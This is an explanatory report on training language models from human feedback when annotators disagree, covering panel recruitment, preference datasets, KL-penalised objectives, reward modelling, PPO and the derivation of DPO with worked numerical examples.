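# Training language models on human feedback when stakeholders disagree: pooled, minimax and minimal-change objectives

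## How human feedback turns a text predictor into an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more responses to the same request and choose the one they think is best, and the developer then adjusts the model to give more responses like the ones they chose. RLHF and some closely related methods that skip the reinforcement learning help turn a system that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. But people often disagree about which response is better, so a developer who trains one model for all of them has to settle, openly or by default, whose judgement prevails.

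### Why predicting text is not enough

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Given "Once upon a", an example from Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a pretrained model will probably produce "time". By producing one token after another, it can write stories, essays and computer code.

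This objective does not reward usefulness. A pretrained model that receives a question may answer it, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. It may also comply with harmful requests. Caputo points out that the most likely continuation of a request for a methamphetamine recipe could well be the recipe. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as a mismatch between predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A larger model that predicts text better does not automatically follow instructions better.

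The method that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models set the sequence that many developers still follow in outline. In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, people wrote good answers, or demonstrations, to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, people ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine responses yields 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores a response by predicting what people would prefer. In the last stage, the assistant generated responses to about 31,000 further prompts without human labels, and reinforcement learning shifted it towards responses that scored well.

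The reward model makes the scheme feasible because it stands in for people, who could never read every response that training produces. Some later methods drop the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. Comparisons also have a practical advantage over marks out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while the model learned almost as much from comparisons.

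### From video games to InstructGPT

Before the method was applied to language models, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. They showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They wanted a way to teach goals that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations in 2018, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2, a large pretrained language model. They trained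 it to write more vivid descriptions by asking people 5,000 times to choose the best of four continuations, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. InstructGPT extended the approach from single tasks to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. Annotators preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and they preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time.

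In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise using 60,000 human choices. The resulting model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles. People nonetheless preferred these summaries to ones written by humans in 84% of cases. The researchers had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. The training worked as designed, in that it taught the model the standard the annotators were applying, but that standard was not quite the one the researchers had in mind.

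Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the same limit, writing that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their hired annotators and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### The terms

That remark distinguishes people who are often lumped together. An *annotator* is a person who gives comparisons or ratings that a developer uses in training, and the *panel* is all the annotators whose feedback trains a given model. A *stakeholder* is anyone whose preferences the assistant ought to respect, on the panel or not. InstructGPT's panel had about 40 annotators, while its stakeholders included at least every customer who would use it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, also distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should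 follow, from others whose interests it should merely take into account. Both are stakeholders as defined here. A *group* is a set of stakeholders whom the developer treats as sharing preferences, either because they share a known trait, such as country or age, or because their feedback looks similar.

The *policy* is the model described by how likely it is to give each possible response to each prompt. The *reference model* is the model before preference training begins. For InstructGPT, this was the model already trained on demonstrations. *Reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, whether it comes from a reward model or another kind of grading.

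### Measuring how far a model has moved

Preference training changes the policy, and much depends on how large a change the developer allows. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Suppose that a reference model answers a certain question briefly half the time and at length half the time, and that after training it answers briefly 90% of the time. For each outcome, take the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average the results using the new probabilities as weights:

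0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero for an unchanged policy and ln 2, or about 0.693, for one that always answers briefly. Reversing the order of the two distributions gives a different value, about 0.511 nats for the change described above. In the original order, the divergence grows quickly when the trained model often gives responses that the reference model rarely gave, and it becomes infinite if the reference model never gave them.

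Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to this quantity from the reward, partly because a reward model trained on the original model's responses becomes unreliable once the policy's responses differ too much from them. The penalty also keeps some variety in the output, and it keeps the text coherent when annotators judge only its style. In two experiments, the researchers adjusted the penalty during training to hold the divergence at 6 and 10 nats, on continuations of 24 tokens. A divergence of 10 nats makes the continuation very different overall, but it averages only about 0.42 nats per token, slightly more than the shift in the example above.

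### What human comparisons still do in 2026

In InstructGPT, people supplied both the examples to imitate and the judgements to optimise. Developers can now get much of this from other sources. When a program can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem whose solution is known, nobody needs to judge which response is better. For open-ended tasks, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model grade the response on each criterion and combine the grades into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes both methods. Reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

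*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained an earlier model in that family. The primary stage used automatically checkable rewards. A stage for software engineering followed, then RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

Even in that last stage, people may be involved only indirectly. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used two existing collections of human preferences and some synthetic safety data, and had a language model trained as a judge compare the candidate responses. The people whose preferences shape such a model are whoever happened to contribute to those collections. *Rufus-Air* (2026) applies the term RLHF to training against an existing, openly available reward model, with no new human labels.

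Developers now also use written specifications of behaviour in place of some human feedback. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution at several stages of training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. This is AI feedback, in which a model compares responses guided by a text that people wrote. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and testing, and adds that no single method teaches every behaviour in it.

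Human comparisons are still in use. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions data from vendors and experienced professionals but not comparisons. It is hard to judge from outside how much comparisons shaped any of these models.

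An assistant's strengths do not all come from later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. The language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind was surprised to find that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from those later stages. The team does not extend the finding to other companies' models.

Comparisons remain useful where there is no answer key. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision in such areas, and rubrics can themselves depend on preferences. In tests on long research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general rubrics written by people predicted which report people would prefer at close to chance, while rubrics from a model trained on human preferences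 reached about 65%. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends preference pairs for subjective preferences that are hard to capture with labels or demonstrations alone. OpenAI similarly contrasts mathematics, which has objective criteria of success, with questions of value, which may have no single answer that everyone can accept. If comparisons are now used mainly in such areas, developers rely on them most where the people making them are likely to disagree. Having a model make the comparisons instead moves the disagreement to whoever writes the specification.

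### Whose feedback, combined how, and how far to go

A developer who trains on people's preferences must decide at least three things: whose feedback to collect, how to combine it when it conflicts, and how far the trained model may move from the reference model. These decisions are easy to confuse because a single training run settles them all. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators comparing the same pair of responses agreed about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from carelessness or close calls, and some may reflect real differences in what people want, but all of it went into one reward model. InstructGPT's training used a KL penalty to limit movement from the reference model, while the runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* used checkable and rubric-graded tasks without a KL penalty.

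Getting one of these right does not fix the others. A developer can recruit a perfectly representative panel and still serve a minority badly by simply pooling the panel's choices. Even the fairest rule for combining feedback cannot recover the views of people who were never asked.

Researchers use the word "minimax" for two different objectives for combining feedback. In *worst-group training*, the developer finds the group that currently gets the least reward and raises that group's reward as far as possible. This is a maximin in terms of reward, but if loss is the negative of reward, it is the same as minimising the largest loss, hence "minimax". *Nash training* doesn't require groups. The developer looks for the policy that does best in comparisons against its strongest rival, the policy people would most often prefer to it. The solution is also called the "minimax winner" or "maximal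 lottery". The two objectives can conflict. Nash training favours a response that most people prefer to every alternative, even if a minority detests it, while worst-group training would try to help that minority.

This report uses "minimal change", which is not a standard term, for methods that start from requirements, such as a minimum expected reward for every group, and then look for the policy closest to the reference model that meets them. An ordinary KL penalty instead grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and training moves the policy further as long as the added reward exceeds the added penalty, whether or not any particular group's requirement is met.

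## Choosing the people who give feedback and the questions they answer

Before recruiting annotators, a developer needs to know what their judgements are meant to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge, and a designer who disagrees with an answer can overrule it. In *evidence*, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know, either about a matter of fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In *authority*, annotators' choices count because the annotators form a representative body, which Coyne compares to a small legislature. This body has some standing to settle how the model should behave, even where no answer is correct.

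### What each role requires

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Someone has misread the designers' standard |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Someone is mistaken |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | The community is divided |
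| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | The panel needs a fair way to decide |

Developers often check annotators' work by measuring how often annotators agree with each other or with reference answers written by the designers. Both checks make sense for extension, where annotators apply the designers' own judgment, and agreement between annotators also makes sense when the question is factual. Both make little sense when the panel is meant to represent a population, because the panel should disagree where the population does.

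The role also affects how to combine answers. If disagreement is just error, recording only the majority's answer loses little information. If the developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, a 60–40 split matters because it shows how divided the community is, and the majority's answer alone would hide that. For a panel with authority, Coyne takes majority rule as a starting point. People who lose one vote have more reason to accept the result if they can expect to win others, but a group that is always outvoted can't expect that.

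Coyne thinks some combinations of roles are incoherent. A developer can't screen annotators for agreement with the designers and then claim the panel speaks for the public. Evidence and authority are more compatible. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because it tends to be right and partly because the jurors were chosen at random.

Coyne's main recommendation is to use separate panels and procedures for separate qualities. The designers could judge tone by their own taste, knowledgeable people could check medical dosages, a community sample could judge offensiveness, and a representative body could decide how to handle political controversy. Coyne acknowledges that this would be expensive and that someone would still have to decide what happens when the qualities conflict. When annotators are asked only which response is better, each of them makes that decision privately.

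### InstructGPT's panel

InstructGPT is the clearest example of extension. Its roughly 40 contractors came through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. To screen candidates, Ouyang and colleagues compared each candidate's flags on sensitive text and rankings of responses with their own, and graded the candidate's written answers to delicate prompts. They also asked which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge sensitive speech about, because they could not legally hire by demographic group. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

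Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and about nine in ten had a degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in these figures.

The researchers wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so they acknowledged that the model followed their own preferences as well as the contractors'. Customers also influenced the model, because they supplied most of the prompts used for comparisons. These customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group towards the company's own networks.

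Coyne finds some features that don't fit extension well. Asking candidates which groups' sensitivities they understand looks like a search for independent evidence. Contractors had written instructions to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't make clear whose idea of harm to apply when ideas differed. One contractor might have guessed what OpenAI wanted while another followed their own conscience, and the data wouldn't show which approach each had taken.

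To check whether the screening had produced a model that suited only the people who passed it, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had not taken the test and had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original panel did, and its members agreed with one another slightly more, 77% of the time against 73%. The researchers also split the original panel into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from.

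InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But the second group came from the same vendors, so its approval is weak evidence of what people outside that labour market would prefer. The training data also reveal little about disagreement within the panel, because the researchers saved money by having most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

### Crowdworkers and larger panels

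Anthropic's researchers took a looser approach in 2022. They recruited crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not filter them for agreement, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They hoped data from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne classes this as evidence, although the researchers also discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which made the workers' judgements less independent.

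The published data from that project contain 169,352 comparisons by 115 people but do not show who made which. Researchers, mostly at Meta, built the Community Alignment dataset partly to fill such gaps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that they hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour. The annotators made 233,319 choices, each among four responses, and 66% of the choices were in languages other than English. The full panel is not a representative sample, but the researchers also assembled a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

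Annotators responded to prompts the researchers had prepared and also wrote their own. According to *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset project that used Community Alignment as a baseline, annotators were instructed to raise something that mattered to them or reflected their values. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people chose from the same responses, so researchers can see how opinions divided. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

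The choices give little sign that people simply reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in the English-language part of the dataset, the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 16.5% of pairs, and less in 15.7%.

### The responses on offer

A varied panel is not much use if the responses it chooses between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, researchers can't learn about this difference from the panel's choices.

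To find out how common this is, the researchers ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts that the World Values Survey has found to be important worldwide: traditional versus secular values, and an emphasis on economic and physical security versus an emphasis on self-expression.

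People within every country varied widely, but the 21 language models tested did not. In English, all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range, and the rest leaned further towards tradition or security than any model did. On average, a set of four responses sampled independently from one model included a traditional response only 15% of the time.

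They addressed this by asking one model to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values. This raised the figure for traditional responses from 15% to 60%, and for responses emphasising security from 30% to 53%. They used the same method for Community Alignment, where the first set of responses in each conversation contained three written this way and one default answer.

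The researchers also tested whether deliberately varying the responses helps a model learn. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset with an unusually varied panel, had an AI judge choose whichever response better expressed a given value, and trained Llama models on the choices. With independently sampled responses, the trained models expressed the value better than the originals about as often as chance would predict. With deliberately varied responses, they did so 70% to 90% of the time. A developer can therefore recruit well and still learn almost nothing about a disagreement if the responses are sampled independently. The experiment does not show that people would like the trained models better, because the same AI judge made the training choices and scored the results.

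### Asking the public for rules

Annotators can also judge rules instead of responses. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to help write a constitution, the kind of document Anthropic uses to guide AI feedback. Their 1,002 participants were a sample of American adults representative by age, gender, income and geography. The survey company could not track race, and the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

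Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Some removals required judgement. For example, they dropped a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so.

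To select from the remaining statements, they sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns and found two. They then scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

The effective cut-off was 0.723. Suppose that group A is twice the size of group B. A statement that 95% of A and 60% of B support has about 83% support overall, but it scores only 0.57 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes. The rule gives the smaller group something close to a veto, but a minority too small to form its own voting group gets no such protection.

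The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They then trained one model on each document. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

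Caputo objects that this is a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles govern the model even when its user rejected them. The scoring rule weakens this objection by leaving out whatever the two groups disagree about. As a result, the public constitution may contain no relevant principle where the public is split, and the model's behaviour will then depend on other parts of its training.

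OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that changed a specification instead. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised parts of it in response to the disagreements. In Coyne's terms, their views were closer to evidence than to authority, because OpenAI decided which disagreements called for a change. Coyne warns developers against advertising a panel's authority while keeping control themselves, because people who never had real power may then seem responsible for harm.

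### How to ask

The format of a question can change the answer. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose one option over another but rate the rejected option higher. InstructGPT's contractors did both tasks, rating each response from 1 to 7 and then ranking the whole set. The instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the researchers discarded ties when they trained the reward model, so a contractor's judgment that two responses were equally good had no direct effect on it.

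The instructions people receive matter at least as much as who those people are. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same person could correctly choose one response under the first instruction and the other under the second. The researchers also suspected that telling contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims had taught the model to hedge when it should have answered plainly.

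Annotators sometimes appear to disagree about values when they are only interpreting a word differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking each of them the same question twice would not reveal this, because both would answer consistently. Using more specific criteria or interviewing the annotators might reveal it.

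It also helps to record who gave each answer. Without at least an anonymous identifier, a developer can't tell whether one person keeps changing their mind or two people hold steady, opposing views. If the data don't record which groups people belong to, such as their country or age group, the developer also can't check whether answers differ between groups or train a model to protect one of them.

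### Answers that are not stable preferences

All of this assumes that people have preferences to report, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often do not. Survey researchers found decades ago that many people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and give a different answer when asked again months later. Others have real concerns but form a judgement on the spot, depending on what the question brings to mind.

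The researchers looked for such answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference, such as when one annotator rated a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as judgements formed on the spot. In one, a person gave an evasive answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have seen it first as balanced and later as a dodge.

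It is unclear how common this is. The main text reports conflicting ratings in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items in PRISM (20%), but an appendix reports them in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%), apparently with the same similarity threshold.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. On three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

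Ghafouri and colleagues are concerned about human feedback on value-laden questions. They expect people to have fairly stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also accept that someone who chooses the same response in three contexts out of four has a weak preference that may be worth training on.

### Filtering and minority views

Removing inconsistent annotators can change which prompts a panel judges harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms panel in half by consistency, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. They then simulated panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

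The 18.6% figure may be too high. The appendix reports 17 changed verdicts when the panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The figure looks like the sum of these counts, 28, divided by the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators would by itself change about 11% of verdicts, which is still enough to matter for a safety classifier.

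It is also doubtful that the filter removes only noise. The researchers measured consistency by how widely a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to the variation expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random, rather than by asking the same question twice. Someone who considers most questions about privacy harmless and a few very dangerous could look inconsistent, while someone who condemns them all would look consistent, even though each might repeat their own answers exactly a week later.

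The annotators this filter removes tend to be more permissive, so the panel becomes stricter. Among 97 annotators, age, ethnicity, politics and the other traits studied predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which is some evidence that the filter does not single out a demographic group. It may still remove minority opinions, since permissiveness about harm is itself an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether such filtering improves the reward model.

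Screening people for agreement with the researchers or the majority is riskier, because it removes dissenters even when their views are consistent. Repeating identical questions is fairer, because someone who gives the same unpopular answer twice still passes.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one. They also suggest that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But they want 15 to 20 repeats before judging an individual, and at 8%, even 15 repeats would require nearly 190 items. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 choices. With so few answers per person, repeats can show how reliable the panel is as a whole, or which questions produce erratic answers, but they are a weak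 basis for dismissing anyone. A developer who intends to remove people can first compare their average answers with everyone else's. If the two differ by as much as 13 points, removing those people changes which values the model learns.

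## From comparisons to a trained model, step by step

Any panel's answers end up in much the same form, as a list of prompts, each with one response that somebody chose and another that they rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method of training a model on such a list and derives a shorter one. Developers still use both methods.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. 80% of stakeholders like A best, the other 20% like C best, and B is a compromise that both groups find acceptable. A response's *utility* to a group is a number for how much that group values it.

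| Response | Reference probability | Majority's utility | Minority's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Before preference training, the majority's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.71, and the minority's is 0.38. We assume for now that every annotator belongs to the majority, so that we can explain how training works separately from the conflict between the groups.

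### Sampling pairs and collecting choices

The developer samples two responses to each prompt from the reference model, and an annotator picks one, so people judge the kind of text the policy will produce when training begins. Many developers instead reuse public comparisons, whose responses may come from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the source of the data.

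Sampling also determines which pairs of responses the panel is asked to compare. In the example, 38% of pairs would contain the same response twice, 30% would set A against B, 20% would set A against C, and 12% would set B against C. There is therefore the least data on responses that the reference model rarely gives.

### Fitting scores to the choices

Next, the developer looks for scores that explain the choices. Most methods assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Writing r(A) for the score of A:

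probability of choosing A over B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the majority's utilities are the true scores, a majority member chooses A over C 73% of the time and A over B 57% of the time.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from random errors in people's perception. Each time someone looks at a response, they perceive its score plus a random error, and they choose the response that looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. Researchers used models of this family to study how people choose urban transport long before anyone applied them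 to chatbots.

The model therefore treats inconsistency as noise around one shared set of scores. It treats disagreement between people with opposite tastes the same way, which is the first problem with pooling. A single score per response also cannot represent a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

To fit the scores, the developer minimises this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

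loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response is one point ahead, the loss is 0.31, and if it is one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Minimising the average loss gives the scores that make the panel's choices most likely. When annotators pick A over C 73% of the time, the best difference between their scores is one point, because a larger difference would add more loss on the other 27% of comparisons than it removed from the 73%.

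The reward model is usually a copy of the model trained on demonstrations, with an extra layer that outputs a number, so it can score responses that nobody has compared. Only the differences between its scores for the same prompt matter, because adding 5 to all of them changes neither the predicted choices nor, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, the best policy.

### Maximising the score at a price

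The developer now looks for the policy that maximises

expected score − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where the coefficient β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This problem has an exact solution. Write π(y) for the probability that a policy gives response y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by e raised to the power of the response's score divided by the coefficient, then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

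The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives each score in terms of the best policy:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Substitute this for the score in the objective, for any candidate policy π. The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The candidate policy has no effect on the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

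For the majority's utilities and a coefficient of 0.5, the multipliers are e² ≈ 7.39 for A, e^1.4 ≈ 4.06 for B and 1 for C. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 3.69, 1.22 and 0.20. Dividing each by their total, 5.11, gives the middle row below.

| Coefficient | A | B | C | Majority's expected utility | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0 |
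| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The coefficient is the number of points subtracted from the score per nat of movement. With a coefficient of 0.5, always answering A would give the full utility of 1 but a penalty of 0.5 × 0.693 ≈ 0.35, for a score of 0.65, which is worse than not training. The best policy has a utility of 0.89 and a penalty of 0.07, for a score of 0.82. With a coefficient of 0.1, going from the middle row to the bottom row takes another 0.43 nats, which adds only 0.04 to the penalty but 0.10 to the utility, so the policy gives A almost every time.

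The scores and the coefficient enter the formula only as a ratio, so doubling every score and the coefficient does not change the policy. A coefficient that suits one reward model may therefore be far too high or too low for another whose scores are on a different scale.

Response B loses most of its probability at the lower coefficient, although the majority likes it nearly as much as A. A difference of 0.3 points divides B's odds relative to A by 1.8 when the coefficient is 0.5, and by 20 when it is 0.1. The minority, who were not asked for their preferences, have an expected utility of 0.18 in the middle row and 0.02 in the bottom one.

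A developer can also maximise the score within a fixed limit on the KL divergence, instead of setting a penalty coefficient. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that the solution has the same exponential form, with the limit determining the coefficient. In the example, a limit of about 0.15 nats gives the same policy as a coefficient of 0.5. Minimal-change designs reverse this by making a small divergence the goal.

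### PPO and its relatives

With three responses, anyone can work out the best policy by hand. A real assistant has far too many possible responses to compute Z, so the developer has to approach the best policy by training.

The standard algorithm is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. From each score the developer subtracts β × (ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y)), which averages out to the KL penalty. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score at each point in an answer. PPO uses these estimates to identify tokens that led to a better result than expected and makes them more likely, but it clips the update so that one batch cannot change the policy much. The updated policy then answers a new batch.

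PPO therefore needs a reward model, a critic, a reference model for the penalty, a supply of prompts, and fresh responses throughout training. This setup is complex, but the separate reward model has advantages. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can evaluate it on its own and train the policy on prompts that no annotator has seen.

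Some newer algorithms do without the critic. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the average score of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also samples several responses to each prompt, and the "group" in its name refers to these responses rather than to people. It compares each score with the average of all the scores, including the one being compared, and in its standard form divides the difference by the scores' standard deviation.

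### Deriving DPO

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) starts from the rearranged formula in the proof above, which expresses a score through the best policy. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues substituted the formula for both scores, the term β ln Z appeared twice and cancelled. That left a loss containing only quantities a developer can compute:

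loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

This is the reward-model loss with each score replaced by β times the log of a probability ratio. Minimising it trains the policy directly. In the example, the policy for a coefficient of 0.5 gives A 1.446 times as often as the reference model does, and C 0.196 times as often. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 2, and multiplying that difference by 0.5 recovers the one-point difference in the majority's utilities.

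Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. DPO needs only the comparisons and the reference model, with no critic or separate reward model, and it doesn't generate text during training.

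A reference model that strongly favours the response people dislike is a problem for both DPO and RLHF when the coefficient is high. With a coefficient of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A against C by 7.4, whatever they were before. If the reference model gave C ten times as often as A, the trained model would still give C more often, although the majority prefers A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, consider such reference models and conclude that the two methods are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough. But the terms in the derivation cancel for a bad reference model as well, and DPO and the KL-penalised objective still have the same optimum.

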